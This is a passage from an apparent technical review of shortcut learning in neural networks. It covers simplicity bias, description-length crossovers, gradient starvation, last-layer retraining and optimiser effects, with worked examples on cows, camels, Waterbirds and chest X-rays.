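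The rise on data from the same source shows that the original networks had missed a rule that works better even on the kind of data they were trained on. Shah and colleagues had already found this with artificial numbers and small networks. Şirin and colleagues interpret the coarse patterns as background features such as shading and camera effects, similar to the traces a hospital's scanner may leave across an X-ray.

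The effect was much weaker for everyday objects. On CIFAR-10, removing coarse patterns improved accuracy by only 0.6%. Şirin and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, one of which is grass. They trained networks on four settings and tested them on a fifth. Removing coarse patterns raised accuracy by 8% in one such test and 4% in another. This is the closest of the simplicity experiments to the cow on a beach, but the procedure removes coarse colours from both the object and the background, so it doesn't measure reliance on grass specifically.

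### Functions that random weights produce

The experiments so far compare particular features. Other researchers have studied more generally why a network would favour simple functions, starting with networks before training. A network with random weights already computes some function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted how often each function appeared across random settings of the weights.

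One experiment used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, a few appeared repeatedly, and all of these were simple, meaning that a compression program could shorten their lists of answers considerably. For example, the function that copies the first input produces 64 noes followed by 64 yeses.

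A result from information theory leads them to expect a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the estimated length of its shortest description in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Each extra bit of description lowers the limit by the same factor. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, though they extrapolated most of that range from a fitted curve.

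Random weights explain what a trained network does only if training chooses fairly evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that it does. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this assumption. Among the functions that fit the training data, training their small network produced particular functions about as often as random sampling would.

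Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function, and varied the size of the initial random weights. Small weights gave a strong bias towards simple functions, and larger weights weakened it. They trained a strongly biased network and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased network made many more errors when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

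The bias has to be extreme to have any effect, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which nearly cancels this growth, so random weights are about equally likely to give any level of complexity. In the other network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions still dominated because there were so many more of them.

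This is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, at least small networks with common settings. It also shows how the bias can cause errors, since the strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the correct one. However, the experiments contain no spurious cue, and they don't show whether a rule based on grass is among the simple functions.

### The length of a description

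The description-length account is the most useful for explaining shortcuts because it predicts how much data a network needs before it stops relying on one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a way of sending labels in as few bits as possible. Two people have the same pictures, but only one has the labels. That person sends the other a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct the rule's predictions.

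If the rule gives the right label a probability p, correcting the prediction costs −log₂ p bits. A prediction that is certain and right costs nothing, and a 50% prediction costs one bit. Even the best possible predictor may have some unavoidable cost, so Marty and colleagues count only the excess above it:

total cost = L + N · D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of excess bits per label. The rule's description length stays fixed as the data grows, but the total number of excess bits from its mistakes increases.

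A hypothetical classifier for cows and camels could use a rule based on the ground, which takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.30 bits per image. It could instead use a rule based on the animal's body, which takes 5,000 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.06 bits per image, which comes from the network sometimes misjudging an awkward pose. It could also use no rule and send each label separately, at one bit per label.

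| Training images | No rule | Ground | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 230 bits | 5,006 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 500 bits | 5,060 bits |
| 20,000 | 20,000 bits | 6,200 bits | 6,200 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 30,200 bits | 11,000 bits |

With a hundred images, it is cheapest to memorise the labels. From about 290 images, the ground is cheapest, and it remains so until

N = (5,000 − 200) / (0.30 − 0.06) = 20,000

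Beyond that, the rule for the body has repaid its longer description.

The figure of 0.30 is close to the average loss from using the ground to predict the label in the hundred photographs of the opening example, where cue and label agree 95% of the time. That loss was 0.20 in natural logarithms, or 0.29 bits. Listing which images are exceptions takes the same number of bits per image, so a network that memorises them needs a list that grows with the dataset.

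If the ground matched the label 98% of the time, the bits needed to correct the ground rule's errors would fall to about 0.14 per image, and the crossover would move to 60,000 images. If instead the network had already learned a lot about animals from other pictures, so that the body rule took only 1,400 more bits to describe than the ground rule, the crossover would come at 5,000 images. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training helps for this reason. When both rules predict equally well, the shorter rule always gives the shorter total description, however much data there is.

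### Testing the crossover

Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimated its length from learning curves. They trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative. At each size, they measured how many more bits the network needed to predict new labels than it would need after full training. The sum of these extra bits is the estimated length of the rule, so a rule counts as short if a network can learn it from few examples.

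The experiments used a version of Colored MNIST in which a digit's colour is a cue to whether it is below five. In one setting, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and the digit always determined it. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on large samples relied on the digit. They switched at close to the sample size where the estimated costs of using colour and using the digit crossed.

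Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying how well the features predicted the label and how complex they were. Across these conditions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. For example, making the colour less reliable made the switch happen sooner, as the formula implies.

The test used small images and fully connected networks with only two hidden layers, because the method requires training many networks. The theory also assumes that a network uses one feature or the other, but the networks in the experiment shifted gradually and used a mixture near the switching point. A correlation between switching points on one artificial task is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that anyone could predict how many photographs it would take to stop a real classifier from using grass.

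Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that it would be difficult to stop networks relying on the background by adding data, since a much larger training set hardly reduced its effect. Their networks may have been far from any crossover to a rule that ignores the background. Alternatively, the simplest rule that fit their photographs may have included the background whatever the size of the training set, since a background is useful whenever the object is hard to recognise.

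### When more data favours the cue

The same formula implies that more data can make a network stop relying on the intended feature. This happens when the intended feature is simple but a more complicated combination of cues predicts the label better.

Marty and colleagues created this situation by flipping 15% of the labels, so that the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They also split the pictures into two groups. In one group, green went with the low-digit label and red with the high-digit label, and in the other the colours were reversed, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge of each picture contained one of 50 patterns belonging to its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then read the label from the colour without error.

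The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the combination of pattern and colour, which would fail on pictures with new patterns. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch. Marty and colleagues conclude that a limited dataset can sometimes keep a network using the intended feature, because there are too few examples to justify learning the more complicated rule.

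The pneumonia case resembles this one in that the hospital added information the network did not get from the lungs. If the formula holds for such networks, more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not make them stop using the hospital, because a rule that includes it always predicts those labels better. The two cases differ only in how simple the cue is. A network needs many examples to learn a hundred arbitrary patterns, but the hospital was easy to identify, so Zech and colleagues' networks could have started using it with relatively little data.

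### Is "simple" just another word for what networks learn?

Saying that networks learn simple functions would explain nothing if "simple" meant only "the kind of function that networks learn". The measures of simplicity differ in how well they avoid this circularity.

| Meaning of "simple" | How researchers measure it | Role of a network in the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Few straight pieces | Count the cuts that a feature needs | None |
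| Low function frequency | Break a known function into waves | None |
| Coarse image pattern | Break the picture into waves | None |
| Compressible answers | Compress the list of outputs | None |
| Common among random weights | Sample weights and count functions | An untrained network |
| Quick to learn | Add up the extra cost while learning | A network trained on one feature at a time |

The first four can be calculated without reference to a particular network, so the claim that networks favour simple functions could be false, and in some cases it is. For example, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (the constants normally added to each weighted sum) cannot learn certain simple low-frequency functions.

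How often a function appears when a network's weights are chosen at random depends on the architecture but not on training. This frequency alone would only describe the network. To avoid circularity, Valle Pérez and colleagues show that the common functions are also simple by separate measures, including compressibility and the size of the smallest logical formula. These measures agree only roughly, and the researchers leave open which best captures the regularities of the real world.

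Marty and colleagues' estimate is the closest to being circular, because it defines a short rule as one that a network learns quickly. They can still use it to make a real prediction, because they measure each feature separately and then predict which one a network will use when both are present. But the estimate can't explain why a network needs fewer examples to learn colour than to learn the shape of a digit.

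### Is the rule for the cue simpler?

Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple. This is plausible for the colour of grass, since a network could detect it with a single threshold on a picture's average greenness. Scimeca and colleagues also found that, for their pictures of simple objects, the smallest network that could learn colour had far fewer weights than the smallest that could learn shape.

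It is less clear that the shortcut is simpler in the other cases. If an X-ray's overall brightness reveals the hospital, a rule based on brightness would be simple by any of these measures. A rule for the metal token has to recognise a small, sharp-edged object whose position varies a little. A chest drain is a thin tube that can curve in many ways, and it isn't obvious that finding one takes a simpler rule than finding a collapsed lung. Networks may rely on drains mainly because drains predict a collapsed lung so well.

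A cue doesn't have to be simpler than the intended feature to become a shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' lists of 300 numbers, the intended feature and the shortcut were each a single number, and a classifier could use either with a single threshold. The two rules are also equally short to describe, since each only has to name one of the 300 positions. The intended feature was the better predictor, so neither the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary nor the length of the rule's description can explain why the classifier relied on the shortcut.

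The shortcut feature was ten times as large as the other feature, which makes relying on it simpler in the sense that networks with random weights do so more often. If a score depended only on these two numbers and the weights followed a standard bell curve, the larger number would decide the sign of the score about 94% of the time. Availability therefore contributes to simplicity under this definition but is a separate cause under the others, so anyone who explains shortcuts by simplicity has to say which definition they are using.

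### Changing the activation function

Mingard and colleagues' results with tanh suggest that the strength of the bias depends on design choices. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such choice, the activation function (a nonlinear function such as ReLU or tanh), could change which feature a network prefers.

They let a program design a function instead of choosing a known one. The program represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the network's accuracy on separate validation images. The process repeated with new starting weights so that the final function would also work in networks trained later.

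In one task, Teney and colleagues joined MNIST digits to CIFAR photographs, with ten classes. Both parts indicated the label in training. In one test only the digit did, and in the other only the photograph did. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when it had to use the photograph. They then designed two activation functions, one for each part. Changing only the activation function shifted the network's preference towards the digit or the photograph.

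They conclude that gradient descent does not inevitably produce simplicity bias, since they used the same training procedure each time. The preference depends on how well the architecture suits each feature. In separate experiments on tabular data, they randomly changed the weights of trained networks. The altered networks with learned activation functions computed more complex functions than those with ReLUs. This supports the idea that an architecture favours the functions that many of its possible weight settings produce.

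This doesn't give engineers an easy way to prevent shortcuts. To design an activation function that led a network to rely on the photograph, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which the digit was useless, so someone had to know in advance that the digit was the shortcut. On ordinary image classification, the functions their program found were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant that is already popular. The bias that leads a network to rely on a digit instead of a photograph seems well suited to classifying images in general.

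The new functions also didn't remove the preference completely. The network remained less accurate on the photographs than one trained on photographs without an informative digit, and with enough training steps it came to depend mainly on the digit again. The architecture can therefore increase a network's reliance on the complex feature, but the course of training also matters. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, changed the training instead, using a modified form of gradient descent to produce a series of networks. Networks from later rounds had much more information about the CIFAR photographs in their middle layers than those from early rounds.

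## How the first cue learned slows the learning of others

The logistic loss may help explain why Puli and colleagues' classifier relied on the shortcut, which the length of the rule doesn't explain. The loss scales each example's effect on the weights by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.018 at a margin of 4. If a network quickly learns one cue that gives most examples large margins, those examples almost stop changing the weights, and the network learns other features slowly or not at all.

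*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a simplified network that learns from two features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only a fraction of them. The frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

### The hundred photographs during training

At the start of training on the hundred photographs of cows and camels, every score is close to zero. Each photograph pushes on the network with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. The animal's body indicates the right label in every photograph, so the whole 50 pushes the network towards using the body.

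Suppose the network has learned only the ground, with a margin of +4 on the 95 majority photographs and −4 on the five minority ones. The last row of the table shows the remaining pull.

| Margins from the ground | Pull of the 95 | Pull of the 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| +2.94 and −2.94 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| +4 and −4 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The push towards the body has fallen to 13% of its starting value, and about three quarters of it comes from five photographs.

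Those five exceptions also push the network away from the ground. At margins of ±4 they outweigh the other 95 examples, so gradient descent reduces the weight on the ground until the two groups balance at ±2.94, the score that minimised the loss for a rule based only on the ground. The push towards the body is then 9.5, or 19% of its starting value, so starvation has slowed the learning of the body but not stopped it. But if the network memorises the five exceptions, their pull disappears as well.

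If the ground instead matches the label in all 100 photographs, nothing limits how large the margins can grow. The total pull falls from 1.8 at a margin of 4 to 0.03 at a margin of 8, so the network could keep training for a very long time and learn almost nothing more about cows.

### A formal definition of starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this idea into a theorem about very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel approximation. In that approximation, the scores are a fixed matrix Φ multiplied by the changes in the weights. Each row of Φ belongs to one training example and lists how much its score changes when each weight changes slightly. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply every row by the example's label, then split the result into perpendicular directions with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

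YΦ = U S Vᵀ

They call each direction in V a feature. Its strength, s, is the matching number in S, and U records how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of the margins of all the examples, weighted by how much of the feature each contains. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where z₂* is the response at the end of training. In other words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the examples mix them slightly and training includes a small penalty on large weights. The logistic loss links the two features. With squared error, perpendicular directions in such a network develop independently.

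An experiment with two classes of points on a plane illustrates the effect. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its nearly straight boundary passed very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and using several standard methods to prevent overfitting all failed to bring back the curve.

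The theorem is of limited help in explaining shortcuts because "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, so a strong feature could be one that predicts the label well or one that is easy to extract. Consider a linear classifier that receives one number for the ground and one for the body, each +1 or −1. If the two agree in 75% of examples, the square of the larger strength is 1.5 per example. Raising the agreement to 95% increases it to 1.9, and then doubling the ground's number to ±2 increases it to 4.8. The strongest direction is also a blend of the ground and the body, so the theorem doesn't strictly show that one starves the other.

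Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, keep the two influences apart. They show that a network learns the cue faster at first if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, and α is the majority's share of the data. The hundred photographs show where the bracket comes from. At the start, the body gets a push of 50, while the ground gets 47.5 from the majority minus 2.5 from the minority, or 45. With features of equal strength, the network would learn the body slightly faster. The ground gets ahead only if it is at least 1.11 times as strong, or twice as strong if it matches the label in only 75% of photographs.

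This proof also relies on the neural tangent kernel, and it covers only the early part of training. Fazla and Hashemi looked for the same order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Using images of landbirds on land, they showed the network the bird and the background separately and measured its scores for each. The background scores levelled off much sooner than the bird scores.

### Limiting the network's confidence

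If large margins cause starvation, keeping them small should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score. Very confident answers then increase the penalty more than they reduce the rest of the loss, so the majority examples keep contributing to the gradient.

They tested the penalty on a version of Colored MNIST in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. With the penalty, it scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% scored by a network trained on grey images.

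The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits, leaving only the colours, both networks chose the label that matched the colour in training about nine times out of ten. The ordinary network was completely confident in those answers, while the penalised one was less confident, so a digit could still change its answer when one was present.

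The improvement is good evidence that overconfidence in one feature can suppress another, but colour was the better predictor in training, so an optimal classifier would have used it too. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on data from the test environment, and they present the result as a demonstration that what a network learns can be controlled. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where hair colour is associated with gender, a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 40% to 83%.

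### A cue that competes with XOR

These theorems describe networks whose features barely change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a network from random weights to the end of training, and this network does learn its features.

Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). The third number, the cue, equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, which form the minority group. The other numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers gives any information about the label by itself, so no weighted sum can compute XOR, but a single weight is enough to use the cue.

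The network has two layers and p units:

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x)

Each unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the input, then multiplies the result by an output weight a. Four units are enough to compute XOR exactly:

½ · [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)]

Training uses the logistic loss and adjusts both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Every batch contains new examples, so the network can't reduce its loss by memorising old ones.

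LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. A unit with a positive output weight is useful only if its weight on the cue is also positive. Where the two signs start out different, the weight on the cue shrinks to zero and then changes sign.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. The weight on the cue grows exponentially, and by the end of the phase the network's answer follows the cue on almost every example.
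- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The cue's growth slows because the majority examples now have large margins. Those same margins suppress the learning of XOR.

The cue dominates Phase Ib because its weight grows faster from the start. If η is the learning rate, θ the initial size of the weights and d the number of values in each example, the weight on the cue grows at each step by roughly η · (|w_cue| + θ). The part of the weights that computes XOR grows by at most about η · (|w_XOR| + θ/√d), leaving out logarithmic factors. Both grow faster as they get larger, but the second term in the parentheses is much smaller for XOR, by a factor of about 100 when d is 10,000.

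In Phase II, starvation slows the learning of the XOR part. Its growth is now multiplied by e^(−γ), where γ is the average margin that the cue provides. For large margins, this factor is almost the same as the pull 1/(1 + e^γ) of a majority photograph.

The main theorem applies when λ is much smaller than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar train the network for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the cue. With high probability, accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a constant. Minority accuracy therefore tends to zero as d grows.

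That condition makes the cue nearly perfect, because the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the examples get longer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed minority of 5%. It also leaves open whether the network would learn XOR if training continued.

### When the minority is large enough

For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR. The cue stops growing when its average margin reaches

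γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

For a minority of 5%, this is log 19 or 2.94, the same margin at which the pulls of the 95 and the five photographs balanced. In a simplified model with one unit, the XOR part then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · γ*

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the average pull of an example at the balance point. For a minority of 5%, it equals 0.095, or 9.5 in total for the hundred photographs. If the XOR part starts at size w₀, it overtakes the cue after time log(√γ*/w₀)/R, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table gives the results for w₀ = 0.01.

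| Minority share | Cue's margin at balance | Growth rate of XOR | Time to overtake the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

By this estimate, XOR always overtakes the cue eventually, but it takes about 22 times as long when the minority is 0.1% rather than 5%.

The formula ignores how XOR's growth changes the margins, which matters little until XOR has nearly caught up. It is not yet known whether the formula holds for networks with many units. In simulations with ten units and 100 numbers per example, a large enough minority made the weights on the cue grow and then shrink, and several units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units continued to compute the cue.

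Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already found much of this experimentally. In one of their tasks, the label depended on whether the count of −1s among ten of the inputs was even or odd, and the cue was the same kind of rule for four other inputs. Simpler cues delayed learning of the intended feature, and even a cue almost as complex caused some delay. Increasing the correlation between cue and label made little difference up to a threshold, then lengthened the delay sharply. With unlimited new examples, the network still learned the intended rule perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 0.99, but on limited datasets the delay worsened final performance.

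The network doesn't always learn the cue first. Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" functions, in which learning a short term helps the network learn the next, longer one. With these functions, the network learned parts of the cue and parts of the intended feature at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as *Just Train Twice*, which stop training a first network early and use its mistakes to identify the minority group.

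### Is the intended feature missing or outweighed?

A network that misclassifies a gull among bamboo may have failed to learn what a gull looks like, or it may have recognised the gull but given the bamboo more weight. Starvation seems to predict the first, since the network stops learning once it can get the answers from the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

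| Training pictures | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All the networks recognised birds about equally well with the background removed, including the one trained without mismatched pictures. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the networks did detect the bird, but on mismatched pictures the background sometimes contributed more to the score than the bird did.

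This suggested that replacing only the last layer, which takes little compute, could repair the network. The last layer of an image network is a weighted sum of numbers calculated by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded that layer, left the others unchanged, and fitted a new last layer on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

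They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the cue. A network trained on pictures in which the two matched 95% of the time scored 77.4% on its worst group, but 93.1% when shown backgrounds without birds. The network had learned the background well, but the bird overrode it in the network's predictions, so a background doesn't always have more influence than the object in front of it.

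Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same method to find out why training on the worst group's loss, as Sagawa and colleagues did, works so well. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after worst-group training. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods tested beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer was retrained. Most of the benefit of these methods came from weighting the features better, not from learning better features.

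Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights on the units that compute the cue. This fits their finding, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's, that different units learn the cue and the intended feature. If the same units computed both, changing the last layer could not separate them so easily.

### Where the knowledge of birds came from

The Waterbirds networks had a large advantage because they had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once without that earlier training and once with the ImageNet-trained weights fixed, so that only the last layer learned from Waterbirds.

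| Training of the earlier layers | Ordinary last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet only | not reported | 88.7% |

A network trained only on Waterbirds still scored close to chance on its worst group, even with a new last layer. One whose earlier layers were trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds came within about four points of the best result. Most of the information about birds therefore came from ImageNet, before the network was exposed to any association between birds and backgrounds. The high scores after retraining the last layer don't show that ordinary training on Waterbirds teaches a network to recognise birds.

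Besides starvation, a lack of data could explain the 53.9%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training pictures, which may be too few for a network to learn about birds from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network trained from scratch on CelebA, which has about 162,000 pictures. Retraining its last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, close to the 88.3% of a network that had started from ImageNet. So a network can learn the intended feature from data with a strong spurious cue if there is enough data.

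The clearest test of starvation trains networks from random initial weights and varies how reliably a cue predicts the label. Shah and colleagues had joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same, but also tried another digit or an item of clothing as the second picture. The second picture always determined the label. When the first digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, a network given a new last layer could identify the second picture almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue.

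When the first digit matched the label every time, the trained networks got nothing right on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the second digit or the clothing well, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the first digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to the full pictures. Although these networks had not been trained on clothing, the new layer distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, about as well as one fitted to the networks trained on both. Much of the information it used for clothing may therefore have been about shapes in general. For the second digit, by contrast, the networks trained on both scored 99%, compared with 92.5% for those trained only on the first digit.

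### Reconciling starvation with retraining

These results fit the arithmetic in the example of the hundred photographs. A few mismatched examples maintain some push towards the intended feature, so a network with enough data and time can learn it. If the cue is perfect and the intended feature is hard to learn, as with the cars and trucks, the push nearly disappears and the network may learn the feature poorly.

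Starvation can also affect the last layer of a network that already has good features. The earlier layers of a network trained on ImageNet provide numbers that distinguish gulls from woodpeckers, but the last layer must still learn how much weight to give them. Once the background has produced large margins on most pictures, training does little to increase those weights, so the network has the information it needs but doesn't use enough of it. Starvation can therefore leave the intended feature missing, present but outweighed, or somewhere in between.

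Retraining the last layer can change only how a network weights the features its earlier layers already compute. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues used a standard test of whether an ImageNet network classifies objects by shape or texture when the two conflict. The network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images had raised it to 81.4%. The original network's earlier layers may not have represented shape well enough for a new last layer to use.

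Like Kina and Petersen's correction for chest drains, the method works only if someone can identify the cue, and it also needs examples in which the cue doesn't match the label.

A cow classifier that starts from an ImageNet network probably recognises the animal's body but gives it too little weight. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues also started from ImageNet, but a network learns little about signs of lung disease from everyday photographs. It has to learn them from the X-rays, and relying on the hospital as a cue could slow that learning. This may be one reason the networks trained on the most unequal cohorts scored lower in Indiana. Fitting new last layers to a cohort with equal rates of pneumonia at both hospitals would help to show whether those networks had learned less about signs of disease or had only given the hospital too much weight.

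Penalising Kina and Petersen's network for encoding chest drains did not improve its reading of the lungs, which is some evidence against starvation in this case. But the penalty itself may have harmed the network.

### Changing the optimiser

If the order of learning matters, changing it should change which feature a network relies on. One way to change the order is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD makes the largest changes in the directions with the largest gradients, so strong features develop first. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, treats each layer's update as a matrix, splits it into perpendicular directions and makes the change in each direction about the same size.

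*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with the Muon optimizer. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, and a feature of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn. A simplified version of Muon learns all the features at the same speed. One might expect this to protect against shortcuts, and earlier papers had argued that SGD's preference for simple solutions is a disadvantage when there are spurious features.

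To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a different place for each of the ten digits. A convolutional network could use either the pixel or the digit's shape. They then tested the network on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the pixel and digit disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. In this case, learning the features more evenly increased reliance on the shortcut.

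The advantage reversed when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter. They tested each network on images without the pixel and compared the highest accuracy each reached during training. SGD did better with a dim pixel and Muon with a bright one, probably because brightening the pixel amplifies it from a weaker cue than the digit to a stronger one. SGD concentrates on the stronger cue, which helps only when that cue is the digit.

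We would expect this result if the first feature learned holds back the others, but it is only indirect evidence for gradient starvation. The theory behind the experiment uses squared error, not the logistic loss, and explains the order of learning without relying on confident examples losing influence on training. Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam, another common optimiser, did not make their network use the second coordinate. The comparison of Muon and SGD also used small networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale.

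If the same pattern holds for photographs, Muon should make a cow classifier rely less on grass when grass is the stronger feature, and more on grass when the animal is the stronger feature.

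## How rare counterexamples and image noise favour the shortcut

Once a network has memorised the five exceptions among the hundred photographs, they no longer push it to use the animal's body. This suggests an answer to Puli and colleagues' question of why a classifier relies on a cue that fails on some training examples when the intended feature fits them all. Using the cue and memorising the exceptions may be easier than learning the intended feature. For linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, "easier" means needing smaller weights, because training favours small weights.

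### The smallest weights that fit

If a weighted sum classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the proportions of the weights nevertheless approach those of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

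This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks almost exponentially once its margin is large. An image with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the images with the smallest margins matter, and training turns the weights toward the direction that raises those margins most for a given size of weights. Soudry and colleagues also showed that the weights approach this direction extremely slowly.

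Researchers usually consider this tendency an advantage. Many weighted sums can fit the same training data, but only some of them work on new examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin guarantees good performance on new data. But the guarantee covers only data from the same source as the training set, where a shortcut also works.

### The cost of memorising five images

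Suppose each of the hundred images has an intended feature, equal to +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a cue, equal to +3 on grass and −3 on sand. Each image also has its own incidental detail, such as a smudge on the lens, represented by a number of size 10 that is zero in every other image. This size is plausible for image noise, because random variation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 pixels has a combined length of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

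A classifier could use the intended feature alone. With a weight of 1 on that feature, every image has a margin of 1, and the squared weight is 1.

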